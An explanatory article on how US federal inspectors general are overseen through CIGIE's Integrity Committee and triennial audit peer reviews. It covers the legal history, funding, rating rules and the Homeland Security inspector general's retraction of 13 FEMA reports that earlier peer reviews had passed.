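# How US inspectors general review and investigate one another, and what AI safety auditors could learn from it

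## Inspectors general and the council that oversees them

An inspector general (IG) heads an independent audit and investigation office, called an office of inspector general (OIG), inside a US federal agency. Congress created these posts to find and prevent waste, fraud and abuse in government programmes. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a primer from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, counts 70 inspectors general as of July 2026. All 70 belong to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE, or the council), whose tasks include overseeing its own members. Offices review the quality of one another's work, and the council's Integrity Committee takes up complaints of misconduct against inspectors general and their senior staff.

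### What an inspector general does

Inspectors general mostly carry out audits, inspections and investigations. An audit usually covers a whole programme, an inspection (or evaluation) looks at one aspect of a programme or at one facility, and an investigation examines what a particular employee, contractor or grantee did. The inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, has used all three to examine long waits for care. Auditors checked waiting times at several hospitals across a regional network. Inspectors examined access to care at a single facility. Investigators looked into allegations that employees at a medical centre in Salisbury, North Carolina, had manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals. Audits and inspections typically end in recommendations to the agency, while an investigation can end in a prosecution or a dismissal.

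To do this, inspectors general can read the agency's records directly, subpoena documents, put witnesses under oath and hire their own staff. The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* places each inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency head, but the agency head may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena (a few agencies have an exception for national security). Inspectors general must also keep Congress informed of problems in the agency. Twice a year, each sends a report to the agency head, who has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may add comments but may not change the report. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the limit is seven days. The President's budget must also show Congress the sum the inspector general originally asked for, next to the sum the President proposes.

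How well these protections hold depends partly on who appoints the inspector general. The 33 establishment IGs serve at cabinet departments and the larger agencies. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent, and only the President can remove them. The 30 designated federal entity IGs serve at mostly smaller bodies, such as the National Science Foundation or the Federal Election Commission, and there the head of the agency does both the appointing and the removing. If a board or commission runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree to a removal in writing. Money follows the same line. An establishment IG has a separate account in the federal budget, whereas the funds of a designated federal entity IG sit inside the agency's own appropriation, where the agency can more easily move them. (The other seven inspectors general, five of them at agencies of Congress and two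 in the intelligence services, work under statutes of their own.)

Gary Kepplinger, general counsel of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, argued in 2009 that auditors are more independent the further removed their appointer is from what they audit. By that measure, establishment IGs, whom the president appoints, are more independent. The Congressional Research Service also notes the concern that presidential appointment makes the post political. Both views can be right, because an IG can be independent of the agency but not of the White House. In early 2025, for example, President Trump removed 18 establishment IGs without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

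### Why someone else has to do the checking

Each of these protections has a drawback. In 1978 a Senate committee justified the new offices by pointing to the conflict of interest that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit. The conflict remains when the auditor is the one being examined. An agency head who opens an inquiry into the agency's inspector general may be responding to real misconduct or retaliating for an unwelcome audit, and the two look much alike from outside.

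Government lawyers faced this problem within four years. In the Justice Department's *Procedures for Investigating Allegations Concerning Senior Administration Officials* (1982), Ralph Tarr of the department's Office of Legal Counsel examined who could lawfully investigate an inspector general. By then, a coordinating council of inspectors general had drafted a procedure for noncriminal allegations against inspectors general. The council's chairman would ask a senior investigator from an office other than that of the accused to establish the facts and report to him.

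The agency head, as the inspector general's supervisor, could investigate the inspector general. But the statute forbids the agency head from obstructing the inspector general's investigations, and Tarr thought an agency head "might find it awkward" to proceed without breaking that rule or appearing to. Tarr considered the inspector general's own staff an obviously poor choice. The agency head might borrow investigators from another agency's inspector general, but while on loan they would perhaps have only the agency head's powers and so lose the subpoena power they have at their own agency.

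Tarr saw greater legal obstacles to the council's own plan. The 1978 Act confined each inspector general to the programmes of one agency. The executive order behind the council gave neither it nor its chairman any power to investigate people, and the council had no money to do so. Tarr did not object to the aim, and suggested that the President, who may oversee appointees directly, could give the council explicit authority, but he left open where the funds would come from. Investigations by peers therefore had no legal basis or budget in 1982, and it took another fourteen years to get both.

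### The law from 1978 to 2022

Congress first tried the model at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1976 and at the Department of Energy in 1977. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended it, creating 12 inspectors general and setting out their duties. An executive order of March 1981 created the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, the coordinating body whose plan Tarr examined.

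The 1988 amendments created the designated federal entity IGs and required external peer review, in which one audit office checks whether another's quality system and work meet professional standards. The U.S. Code's *Duties and responsibilities* limits these reviews to federal audit bodies, including GAO, so nearly all eligible reviewers are other IG offices. Private accounting firms may carry out audits for an inspector general but may not perform these reviews.

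Procedures for handling misconduct took longer to develop. In 1992 *Executive Order 12805* set up two councils, one for inspectors general appointed by the President and one for the rest, both under the same official from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. That official, in consultation with the members, established an Integrity Committee. Meanwhile, members of Congress were complaining about how allegations against senior staff were handled, and GAO's *Inspectors General* (1996) reviewed the cases from 1990 to 1995 at 28 offices.

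In March 1996, President Clinton called for "an independent investigative mechanism" in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12993* (1996). The order met both of Tarr's objections, which concerned authority and money. It empowered the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), whose representative chaired the committee, to investigate allegations that no other agency could take. It also let the committee borrow staff from member agencies and charged the cost to the agency that employed the accused.

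Until 2008, the system for handling misconduct rested on presidential orders, which a later President could revoke. The *Inspector General Reform Act of 2008* (2008) put it into statute by merging the two councils into CIGIE and giving the new council an Integrity Committee. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 gave inspectors general wider access to agency records, changed the committee's membership and investigative procedures, and made the council responsible for settling jurisdictional disputes between offices. Two Acts of 2022 required fuller reasons for removing an inspector general, narrowed the choice of acting replacements, and required the council to report on the committee's cases every six months. Congress also asked in 2022 that, as far as possible, only establishment offices investigate other establishment offices.

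### How the council works and who pays for it

The U.S. Code's *Establishment of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency* describes the council as an independent entity within the executive branch. In 2025 its members included 72 inspectors general, according to the council's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, though the number changes as Congress creates and abolishes offices. The other six members are two officials from the Office of Management and Budget and one each from the FBI, the Office of Government Ethics, the Office of Personnel Management and the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers.

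The council has a chair and an executive chair. Its members elect the chair from among the inspectors general for a two-year term. The chair convenes meetings, hires staff, sets up committees and picks the inspectors general who serve on the Integrity Committee. The executive chair is OMB's deputy director for management, and so belongs to the administration whose agencies the inspectors general audit. The executive chair presides over meetings and can authorise agencies to pool money for the council's work. The executive chair also receives the Integrity Committee's investigation reports and must later tell the committee what the President or agency head did about them. In mid-2026 CIGIE's *Committees* listed Eric Ueland of OMB as executive chair and Cheryl Mason, the inspector general for Veterans Affairs, as chair. The chair appoints a vice chair, who must come from a different category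 of inspector general. Mason chose Jeremy Kirkland of the Defense Intelligence Agency, a designated federal entity IG.

CIGIE has a tiny staff for its remit. It planned for 34 full-time posts in fiscal year 2026, 14 of them in training, and relies on people from the member offices for much of its other work.

The member offices also supply most of the money. Each one pays an assessment in proportion to its own annual funding. The offices put the sum into their budget requests, Congress appropriates it to them, and the council then collects it into a revolving fund that does not expire at the end of the year. What it collects in one year pays for the next. Tuition from training courses adds a few million dollars, and Congress contributes directly to particular projects, chiefly a public website of inspector general reports called Oversight.gov. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee*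 (2026) gives the figures for five fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Annual operating budget | Revolving fund at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.8 million | $15.8 million |
| 2022 | $11.6 million | $19.0 million |
| 2023 | $12.4 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $19.7 million |
| 2025 | $15.0 million | $23.8 million |

The council's operating budget, which includes only what the assessments pay for, grew by about 39% in four years. The fund is larger because it also holds tuition and unspent appropriations. The Integrity Committee's allocation from the fund was $1.3 million in 2025.

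The members vote on both the assessment and the operating budget, so inspectors general decide how much to spend on overseeing one another. This is a clear weakness if one fears that colleagues will go easy on each other. The arrangement could spare the council from having to ask the officials its members audit for money every year, but the money passes through OMB, which withheld it in the autumn of 2025 and shut the council down for more than a month. In September, American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a bill to abolish the council.

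### Bad work and bad conduct

Peer reviews of audit work use standards set outside the council. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, issues the government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book or GAGAS (generally accepted government auditing standards), and the law requires every inspector general under the 1978 Act to follow them. Their main requirement is that auditors plan and carry out the work to gather "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their conclusions. The standards also require an audit organisation to monitor the quality of its audits and summarise the results every year, and each audit to have a supervisor who follows its progress and reviews the team's work.

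Inspections and investigations have separate standards, which the council writes itself. The inspection standards are looser, since they call for adequate supervision and require no annual report on quality. Offices also review one another's inspections and investigations, but in those fields the peers wrote the rules they apply.

Peer reviewers check whether an office's quality controls exist and operate, and whether its staff follow the standards. Peer review takes place regularly, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The Integrity Committee acts on complaints about individuals. According to GAO, it looks for abuse of authority, substantial misconduct such as gross mismanagement, serious violations of law, and conduct that undermines the independence or integrity expected of the post.

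Peer review can easily miss problems that the Integrity Committee would investigate, and vice versa. Reviewers reading the files of an inspector general who punishes whistleblowers might find every audit in order. If an honest inspector general's auditors draw large conclusions from thin evidence, a peer reviewer ought to object, but the Integrity Committee would not normally pursue the matter. The findings also go to different people. Peer reviewers tell an office what to fix in its own system. When the Integrity Committee completes an investigation, it sends its report and recommendations to the appointing authority, the President or agency head who can discipline or remove the person investigated. For the inspector general of a designated federal entity, that authority is the head of the agency the inspector general audits.

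## Carrying out and rating an audit peer review

Each office that audits under the government auditing standards must have an outside team review it at least once every three years. According to GAO's *External Peer Review*, the team checks whether the office has "reasonable assurance" that its work meets professional standards. In auditing, that term means a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. The reviewers read a sample of audits to see whether the office's quality system works, but they do not redo the audits.

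Inspectors general have had their own written guidance for these reviews since 1989, the year after Congress made the reviews compulsory. CIGIE's *IG Peer Reviews* lists the current edition, dated March 2026, with ten appendices, eight of them checklists. An older edition, CIGIE's *Guide for Conducting Peer Reviews of Audit Organizations* (2014), describes the process from the first informal contact to the final report. The council issued new editions in 2020 and 2026, so some of the 2014 rules will have changed. But the 2026 revision dealt mainly with the auditing standards' chapter on how offices manage quality, and the sequence of steps is probably much the same.

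### Who reviews whom

The council's Audit Committee runs the programme and assigns the reviewers on a three-year schedule, which currently runs from 2026 to 2028. Under the 2014 rules, a review normally covered one year of work, ending on March 31 or September 30, and the report was due six months later. The next review covered the year ending on the same date three years later.

Every office therefore knew well ahead which of its years a team would inspect, and that the two years in between would normally not be inspected. An office that wanted to look good could concentrate its effort on the inspected years. However, a team could widen the period if it saw a need, and it could ask for the office's internal quality reports from all three years.

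In 2014, an extension of more than three months required the consent of both the Audit Committee and GAO. CIGIE's *Audit Peer Review Subcommittee* describes the present routine, in which the office under review writes to the committee's chair to explain the delay, and the chair obtains GAO's agreement. The subcommittee also handles requests to change the schedule. It tries to fit audit reviews around the separate reviews of inspections and investigations, and asks the affected offices to agree before it makes a change final.

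The schedule groups offices by the size of their audit staff. In CIGIE's *Audit Peer Review Schedule for the 3-Year Period (2011-2013)* (2011), the group with fewer than ten auditors included the inspector general's office of the Appalachian Regional Commission, which had one auditor. Its next reviewer was to be the Capitol Police inspector general's office, which also had one auditor. Grouping by size keeps a tiny office from being reviewed by people used to running audits with dozens of staff, but the reviewer may have little more experience than the office under review.

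The council also appears to avoid having two offices review each other. In CIGIE's *I&E Peer Review Schedule for the 3-Year Period (FY 2024-2026)* (2026), which covers inspections and evaluations, the assignments for one group of twelve offices mostly form a chain. For example, the office at Housing and Urban Development reviews the one at Defense, Veterans Affairs reviews Housing, State reviews Veterans Affairs, and Interior reviews State. No two of the twelve review each other. In CIGIE's *I&E Peer Review Schedule for the 3-Year Period (FY 2027-2029)* (2026), at least nine of the twelve have a different reviewer than in the previous schedule.

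This prevents two offices from agreeing to pass each other. Each reviewing office still has a less direct incentive to be lenient, because another member of the same council will examine its files within about three years.

CIGIE's 2014 guide required the reviewing office and each team member to be independent of the reviewed office, its staff and the audits in the sample. The team had to look for threats to that independence and apply safeguards against them. A member who had recently worked in the reviewed office would be an obvious threat. A team captain ran the review and reported to someone in the reviewing office whose position would protect the review's objectivity. Members needed a thorough knowledge of the auditing standards and, if the audits were classified, security clearances. Earlier peer review experience was desirable but not required. Several offices could lend staff to a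 joint team.

### Agreeing the terms

The office under review makes the first, informal contact. In the 2014 procedure, the reviewing inspector general then sent a signed engagement letter and asked for a formal opening meeting. At that meeting, the reviewed office's managers explained how they organised their work and which software held their audit files, and the two sides went through a memorandum of understanding that the reviewers had drafted. Both inspectors general signed the memorandum before fieldwork began.

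CIGIE recommended the memorandum but did not require it, and supplied a model. The model covered the timetable, how the team would share preliminary findings, who would sign the drafts, how long the reviewed office had to reply, and which office would answer freedom of information requests for the review's papers.

A document like this could easily be used to keep reviewers away from awkward subjects. The guide told the parties not to restrict the team's work "in any way", and if restrictions existed anyway, the two offices had to consider whether they amounted to a scope limitation. The published report states a scope limitation when the reviewers could not get something they needed. A flood might have destroyed the files of many audits, or the office might have withheld audits on sensitive topics and left the team no other way to test them. A scope limitation does not lower the rating,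 so an office can receive a "pass with a scope limitation".

The reviewing office pays its own travel costs and supplies its own staff, so a more thorough review costs it more. Teams had to record the days and money they spent to help the next team plan.

### Studying the quality system

The team begins by collecting documents. In 2014 it collected the office's policies, semiannual reports to Congress, audit plans, a printout from its audit tracking system and its staff's training records. It also obtained the previous peer review and a written account of what the office had done about the recommendations. The office completed one part of a form on its policies, and the reviewers completed the other, giving their opinion on whether those policies were adequate. CIGIE expected an office to have policies on leadership, independence and ethics, accepting new work, staffing, conducting and reporting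 audits, and monitoring quality.

Reviewers also asked about audits that the office had started and then cancelled. A cancelled audit may leave no report, so an outsider would be unlikely to notice if an inspector general had cancelled one to please the agency. The reviewers checked whether the auditors had documented their results up to that point, why they had stopped, and how they had explained the decision to the officials concerned.

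The team also asked for a list of "nonaudit services", meaning other professional work, such as preparing financial statements, that the office had done for its agency over the previous three years. Auditors who help prepare accounts are badly placed to audit them afterwards, so the team wanted to know what safeguards the office had applied.

In 2022 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accounting profession's main US body, issued new standards for quality systems, and GAO built them into the Yellow Book two years later. CIGIE's *Update of the Guide for Conducting Peer Reviews of Audit Organizations* (2026) describes the older approach as a "checklist-based" system of quality control. Under the new risk-based approach, called quality management, the leaders of an audit office must work out what could make their audits go wrong, design measures against those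 risks, and monitor whether the measures work.

Under the new rules, a hypothetical office that has just lost half of its experienced auditors should end up with different safeguards from one that has begun to rely on unfamiliar data, because the two face different risks. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) lets the quality system vary with an office's size and complexity. It also puts more emphasis on leaders' responsibility for quality and on active monitoring, and provides for optional quality reviews of individual audits. An office that works under two sets of quality standards no longer has to run two separate systems.

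Audit offices had to design and implement the new system by December 15, 2025, and should complete their first evaluation of it by December 15, 2026. The revised standards apply to performance audits, which examine how well a programme works, if they began on or after the 2025 date, and to financial audits for accounting periods beginning on or after that date. According to AssurX (2026), a software vendor, federal audit bodies could delay the change until March 16, 2026 because government funding lapsed in late 2025.

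For a few years, peer reviewers will need both guides. CIGIE has told them to use the 2020 guide for work done under the 2018 Yellow Book and the 2026 guide for work done under the 2024 version. A single review may need both if it covers audits done under each version. The forms reflect the new approach. The first appendix, titled "Policies and Procedures" in 2020, is now a "System Design Summary".

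This probably makes the reviewers' job harder. Deciding that a fellow inspector general has overlooked an important risk takes more knowledge of the office, and more nerve, than checking whether the office has a written policy on supervision. Few peer reviews can have tested the new systems yet, because the offices' own first evaluations are only now falling due.

Volunteers from the inspector general offices led the drafting of the 2026 guide, consulting GAO and the AICPA. The guide then went to the Audit Committee, the council's Executive Council and the full membership for approval. So although outsiders write the audit standards, the offices under review write and vote on the procedure for testing compliance with them.

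### Choosing and reading the audits

The 2014 guide set no minimum number of audits to review. The team had to read enough of them to reach "a defendable conclusion", and it based the number on its assessment of where the office was most likely to fall short. The sample had to be a reasonable cross-section of the office's work, including assignments it had terminated. It had to include at least one audit that the office's own quality staff had already checked, which let the team compare its view with theirs. If the office used its own staff to audit financial statements, the sample also had to include at least one of those audits.

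The team did not disclose its choices until it was ready to start reading, and regional offices found out only when the reviewers arrived, which left little time to tidy a file. CIGIE told the team to request a signed statement from the head of audit if the office could not produce a file within a reasonable time. The statement had to explain the delay and either confirm that the documentation met the standards, including the evidence that a supervisor had reviewed the work, or explain why the head of audit could not confirm it.

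For each audit, a reviewer reads the report and its working papers and fills in a checklist. CIGIE's *Checklist for Review Engagements Performed by the Office of Inspector General*, from the March 2026 guide, covers a less extensive examination than a full audit, in which auditors state whether they know of any significant changes that should be made to the information they examined. It has 30 numbered questions, most of which cite the paragraph of the standards they are based on, and a closing assessment. The reviewer marks each question yes, no or not applicable and can add comments.

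The questions vary greatly in importance. One is whether the title of the auditors' report contains the word "independent". Another is whether the auditors put their final file together within 60 days of releasing the report. If they changed the file later, the reviewer checks that they recorded who made the change, when and why. Other questions concern the substance of the work, such as whether the staff were competent to do it, whether they asked the right people about suspected fraud, and whether they gathered enough evidence to support their conclusion. The reviewer records every "yes" with the same tick, although checking a title takes seconds and judging the evidence properly could take days.

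Finally, the reviewer assesses whether the office complied with the standards and its own policies in that piece of work. Where the reviewer has marked "no", the team should ask the auditors why. Teams may adapt the checklist, and it does not replace their judgment.

Interviews give the team a source besides the files, and give junior auditors a rare opportunity to tell an outsider how the office works. The auditing standards require the team to ask staff at various levels whether they understand and follow the quality rules. CIGIE's 2014 guide added an optional questionnaire. It advises that a few negative answers might come from a misunderstanding or a personality conflict with a supervisor. If many staff report that nobody told them about a policy, or that colleagues ignored it, the whole system could have a weakness, and the team should investigate further.

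An inspector general who hires a private accounting firm must ensure that the firm follows the auditing standards. The reviewers examined only how the office had supervised the firms on a selection of these contracts, including the audit of the agency's financial statements if a firm had done it. They did not visit the firms or open their working papers.

### How a flaw becomes a rating

The 2014 guide used four terms for problems, from least to most serious. A "matter" is anything the team notices that warrants a closer look. One or more related matters become a "finding" if they create more than a remote possibility that the office would fail to meet professional standards. Findings become a "deficiency" if, because of their cause, pattern or importance, they could leave the office without reasonable assurance of meeting those standards in at least one important respect. A "significant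 deficiency" means that the system as a whole does not provide reasonable assurance.

An office is rated "pass" if the review team reports nothing worse than findings, "pass with deficiencies" if it reports a deficiency, and "fail" if it reports a significant deficiency. When the team reports a deficiency, it can still vouch for the office's system apart from the problems it describes, but a significant deficiency means it cannot vouch for the system at all.

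Suppose a team reads six audits and finds one with no record that a supervisor reviewed the work before the report came out, which the standards require. This is a matter, and the team asks the auditors about it, since they may be able to produce the missing record. If they cannot, the team may well treat it as a finding and mention it in a separate letter, and the office still passes. If four of the six audits have the same gap, in several regional offices, and two of those reports draw conclusions that the evidence does not support, the team has good grounds to call the problem a deficiency. If it then discovers that nobody in the office reliably checks evidence before publication, readers have little reason to trust any of the office's reports, and the rating should be a fail.

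CIGIE set no numerical threshold for drawing these lines, so the review team had to use professional judgment. The main test was how far readers could rely on the audit reports. A report might be unreliable because it misstated the evidence, contained serious errors of logic, drew unsupported conclusions, or misdescribed how the auditors had done the work. The team also had to consider how widespread the problem was.

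Several of the detailed rules made a low rating hard to give. An isolated deficiency was not enough unless it was grave enough to destroy the office's credibility. A badly designed quality system was ordinarily not enough either, unless the team also found significant and widespread deficiencies in the audits it sampled. If an office set itself stricter rules than the Yellow Book and broke them, the breach did not count towards the rating. A reviewer who alleged a violation had to cite the exact requirement, although the standards leave much to judgment. For example, they require proper supervision without specifying what a supervisor must do.

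There are good reasons for most of this. An office should not be penalized for setting itself a higher standard than required, and an audit report can be sound even if the office's manual is out of date. The treatment of contracted work is harder to defend. Poor supervision of a private firm could not affect the rating, however bad it was, because the guide did not count supervising an audit as an audit. Yet work by outside firms "may be significant in many OIGs", according to the guide. An inspector general could therefore fail to properly supervise the firm that audited the agency's accounts and still receive a clean pass.

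### The draft and the reply

The reviewed office sees the results first. In 2014 the team produced a draft for discussion, then a formal draft for the office's official response. The guide suggested that the senior audit officials of the two offices exchange the drafts, and that one inspector general send the final report to the other. In between, the two sides met to go through the findings. The reviewed office had to respond in writing to each recommendation, saying what it had done or planned to do and by when, or why it thought no action was necessary.

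Seeing a draft in advance lets the reviewed office correct mistakes, a chance inspectors general also give their own agencies, but it also gives the office time to argue for a better rating. CIGIE encouraged the two offices to settle disagreements before publication. If they could not, they could consult the chair of the Audit Committee, but the reviewing office made the final decision on the rating. This protected reviewers who refused to change a rating, but no outside body checked the decision when a reviewer gave in. The Audit Peer Review Subcommittee now handles disputes over reports.

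A report with a pass rating lists no deficiencies and makes no recommendations. Lesser findings go into a "letter of comment", along with any criticism of how the office supervised private firms. The report must mention the letter, but under the 2014 rules the office did not have to publish the letter or include it in its report to Congress, so the public could know that the letter existed without knowing what it said.

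### Publication, repairs and a bad rating

The peer review report is public. Under the 2014 guide, the reviewed office was to publish it, for example on its website, and send copies to the head of its agency, the chair of the council and the chair of the Audit Committee. The Department of Education OIG's *Strategic Plan* links to audit reviews of that office dated September 16, 2021 and September 16, 2024.

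According to CIGIE guidance, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires each inspector general to include the results of peer reviews of the office in semiannual reports to Congress, along with any recommendations the office has not fully carried out. Inspectors general must also list any unfinished recommendations they made to other offices, so an office that drops a recommendation without reporting it risks having its reviewer report it.

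This matters because reviewers had no duty to follow up their own recommendations, according to one comment in CIGIE's *Audit Committee*, a survey of offices on the 2009 guide. Under the 2014 edition, the next review team had to assess how well the office's fixes had worked and identify any deficiency that had come back. The earlier reviewers kept their papers until that next review was over so that the new team could do this. But an outsider might not check the fix for a weakness found in 2014 until 2017.

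In 2014, the only automatic consequence of a rating below a clean pass was that the office could not review other offices. If an office was already reviewing another when the formal draft of its own review showed that it was about to lose its pass, it had to tell the Audit Committee, which could reassign the work. The office could regain its standing early by requesting a review outside the normal cycle and showing that it had fixed the problems.

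This is an odd punishment, because reviewing another office takes staff time and travel money. An office with a bad rating was spared that work, and the others had to do it instead. The damage to its reputation was probably a much stronger deterrent. Inspectors general tell agencies to follow the rules, and an agency head who resents an audit would readily cite a published report that the auditors had broken their own rules.

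The bar also did not cover offices that had a "modified" review, because these reviews gave no rating. An office had this kind of review if it had completed no audits under the Yellow Book in three years but kept audit policies in case it needed them. The reviewers only checked whether the policies were up to date and consistent with the standards. A team from such an office could therefore have reviewed an office that did audits every month, provided that its members knew the standards well enough.

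### Inspections and investigations

Peer reviews of inspections and of investigations have their own guides and schedules.

| | Audits | Inspections and evaluations | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standards | Yellow Book, issued by the Comptroller General | The council's Blue Book | The council's investigation standards (2025) and the Attorney General's guidelines |
| Latest review guide | March 2026 | July 2023 | 2025 |
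| Frequency | At least every three years; current schedule 2026–2028 | Three-year cycle; current schedule 2024–2026 | Current schedule covers fiscal years 2026–2029 |
| Outcome | Pass, pass with deficiencies or fail | Pass, pass with deficiencies or fail | An assessment of compliance with the standards and of the use of police powers |

Reviews of inspections closely follow the audit model. AmeriCorps OIG's *Peer Reviews* explains that an office gets a full review if it issued at least one report under the Blue Book in the three years before the cycle began, and a modified review otherwise.

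Peer reviews of investigations cover matters that auditors never deal with. Many inspectors general employ criminal investigators with law enforcement powers, and the reference documents in CIGIE's 2025 guidelines include rules on confidential informants and undercover operations. Reviewers have one checklist for individual closed cases and others for how the office uses its law enforcement powers and handles digital evidence. The Integrity Committee's investigations of inspectors general have no peer review of this kind.

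### Three published reviews

GAO has its own inspector general, whose office goes through the same peer review process as the others. GAO's *Peer Review Reports* records that the inspector general's office at the Government Publishing Office reviewed GAO's in 2024 and gave it a rating of pass. GAO (2024) dated the report September 9 and published it a week later.

In August 2026, the inspector general's office at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civil service, finished a review of the evaluation unit in the inspector general's office at the Peace Corps, the federal volunteer programme. OPM OIG's *External Peer Review Final Report* (2026) covers the year to March 31, 2026. The two offices had signed a memorandum of understanding. The review team followed the July 2023 guide, concluded that the Peace Corps office had a suitably designed quality system and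 complied with it, and gave it a pass. The opinion nearly repeats the wording that the 2014 audit guide prescribed for a pass. Standard wording makes ratings comparable across offices, but it does not distinguish an excellent office from one that only just met the standards.

A review from local government had a more mixed result. WSSC Water, a water and sewer utility in the Maryland suburbs of Washington, has an inspector general who does not belong to the federal council and whose reviewers can come from anywhere. Its two reviewers were a retired inspector general of the Library of Congress and the director of a police accountability team in the Cleveland mayor's office. Arrington and Anderson (2025), in *Peer Review Opinion Letter 2025*, passed the audit division, which complied with GAO's standards. They found that the investigation division did not comply in how it conducted investigations,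 and rated it a pass with deficiencies. They placed no limitations or qualifications on their opinion.

A single overall grade would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to review each kind of work separately. But separate ratings can also weaken the consequences of a poor result. Under the federal council's 2014 rules, only the audit rating decided whether an office could review other offices' audits, so a federal office with the same results would have kept that right despite the failings in its investigations.

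## Judging whether peer review catches bad audits

Readers could take a passed peer review to mean that an audit office followed the rules, that its conclusions were right, or that it audited what most needed auditing. An office can do any one of these without the others. Suppose an inspector general's staff report that patients at a veterans' hospital get appointments promptly. The auditors may have planned, supervised and documented the work as the Yellow Book requires and still be wrong, because hospital clerks had falsified the dates. Or they may be right about the appointments while nobody examines a more dangerous problem in the pharmacy.

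Peer review mainly tests whether an office followed the rules, and only partly tests its conclusions. Reviewers check whether the evidence in the file supports the published findings, but they do not return to the audited site, so they will usually miss false evidence that looks sound. They also give little scrutiny to the office's choice of subjects. They see its audit plan and ask about cancelled audits, but an office can pass while ignoring the largest risks in its agency.

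Reviews of inspections can be even narrower. According to GAO's *DHS Office of Inspector General* (2021), reviewers in 2020 had to assess only seven of the council's inspection standards, including planning, evidence and follow-up. They did not have to assess competence, independence, professional judgment or timeliness.

### Thirteen retracted reports

The best-documented failure comes from the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), which has about 700 employees. In 2017 and 2018 it retracted 13 of its audit reports, published between 2013 and 2017. Each covered how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the department, first responded to a disaster. In a summary of its later inquiry, DHS OIG (2019) acknowledged that the reports had called FEMA's response efficient, effective or both without sufficient evidence.

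The trouble began in 2011, when the office changed how it reviewed FEMA's disaster deployments. Government Executive's *Homeland Security Watchdog Issues Unusual Retraction of 13 FEMA Reports* (2019) traces the change to two senior officials, John Kelly and Michael Beard. The office had previously reviewed only selected deployments, to help FEMA work better. It would now review every deployment and judge whether FEMA's response had been effective, but nobody wrote criteria for that judgment. The reviews were also supposed to meet the Yellow Book's standards for a formal audit, and the leaders did not make this clear to all of their staff. The teams came to draft their reports to a formula that produced generally positive results, and staff thought of them as "feel good" reports.

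Accounts differ on how far this was deliberate. In its own summary, the office blames poor communication by senior leaders, a flawed model for the reports, and weak planning, supervision and fact-checking. The Washington Post, in a story carried by the Press Herald, reported that the internal review found Kelly had overridden auditors who saw problems with FEMA's work. The difference matters for peer review because a reviewer can notice that a file lacks evidence, but the file may contain no trace of a finding that a manager told the auditors to leave out.

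Members of Congress exposed the problem in July 2017, when the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to U.S. Department of Homeland Security Inspector General* (2017) discussed the government's response to floods in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and committee members complained of inaccuracies in the office's work. The office withdrew one report that year, and an internal review finished in March 2018 led it to withdraw twelve more. Committee members then asked whether the cause was a "people problem" or a "process problem", and the office carried out a broader inquiry. Kelly, by then the acting inspector general, recused himself. The inquiry's report came out in May 2019. Ainsley and Lederman (2019) reported that Kelly told staff in June that he would retire earlier than planned. Kelly said that nobody in Congress or the department's leadership had asked him to go.

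Paul Light, a New York University professor who has long studied inspectors general, told Government Executive that he could not think of another such retraction. That could mean that audits this bad are rare or that hardly anyone finds them. The history of this office's peer reviews somewhat supports the second explanation.

### What the peer reviewers had concluded

| Review issued | Work reviewed | Rating |
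|---|---|---|
| June 28, 2012, by the Postal Service's inspector general | Year to September 30, 2011 | Pass |
| June 10, 2015, by the Justice Department's inspector general | Year to September 30, 2014 | Pass |
| August 27, 2018, by the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general | Year to September 30, 2017 | Pass with deficiency |
| March 2021 | Fiscal year 2020 | Pass |

The 2012 team could not have caught the retracted reports, because the office had not yet published them. The team did see similar weaknesses. USPS OIG's *External Quality Control Review of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2012) reports a sample of 13 of 147 audit reports, with an emphasis on higher-risk work. Its appendix lists eight audits by the office's own staff and five by contractors, which together are apparently the 13 sampled. Peer reviewers do not reread contracted audits, so they probably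 read only the other eight in full.

In a separate letter of comment, USPS OIG (2012) described 24 steps in four audits that showed no sign of a supervisor's review before the reports were published. One audit manager said that she traditionally approved some steps after publication. Two teams had no record that an assistant inspector general or a delegate had approved the audit plan, as required, and two statements in one draft report had references that did not lead to supporting evidence. The reviewers judged all of these problems too minor to affect the rating. DHS OIG later blamed the 13 bad reports on problems in the same areas of planning, supervision and reference checking.

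The letter looks like a warning in hindsight, but reading too much into it would be unfair. Reviewers could probably find a few missing signatures at most large audit offices, and managers at this one attributed many of the lapses to oversights or a troublesome software upgrade. The office agreed to fix all the listed problems.

The 2015 review is harder to excuse. The new method was about four years old by then, and the year under review fell early in the period from 2013 to 2017 when the flawed reports appeared. If any of them came out that year, the reviewers either did not select it or selected it and thought its faults unimportant. DHS OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2017) records that the office received a rating of pass and had carried out all of the reviewers' recommendations. DHS OIG's *OIG Resources*, a list of publications, gives the dates of this review and the next.

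A peer review did identify the problem in August 2018, more than a year after Congress had complained and five months after the internal review. According to DHS OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2018), the reviewers found that one disaster assignment from their sample and seven others that the office had terminated departed from the auditing standards in planning, assessing evidence, supervision and reporting. They rated the office "pass with deficiency." Chris Currie of GAO told Federal News Network that among auditors "this is not the passing grade that you want."

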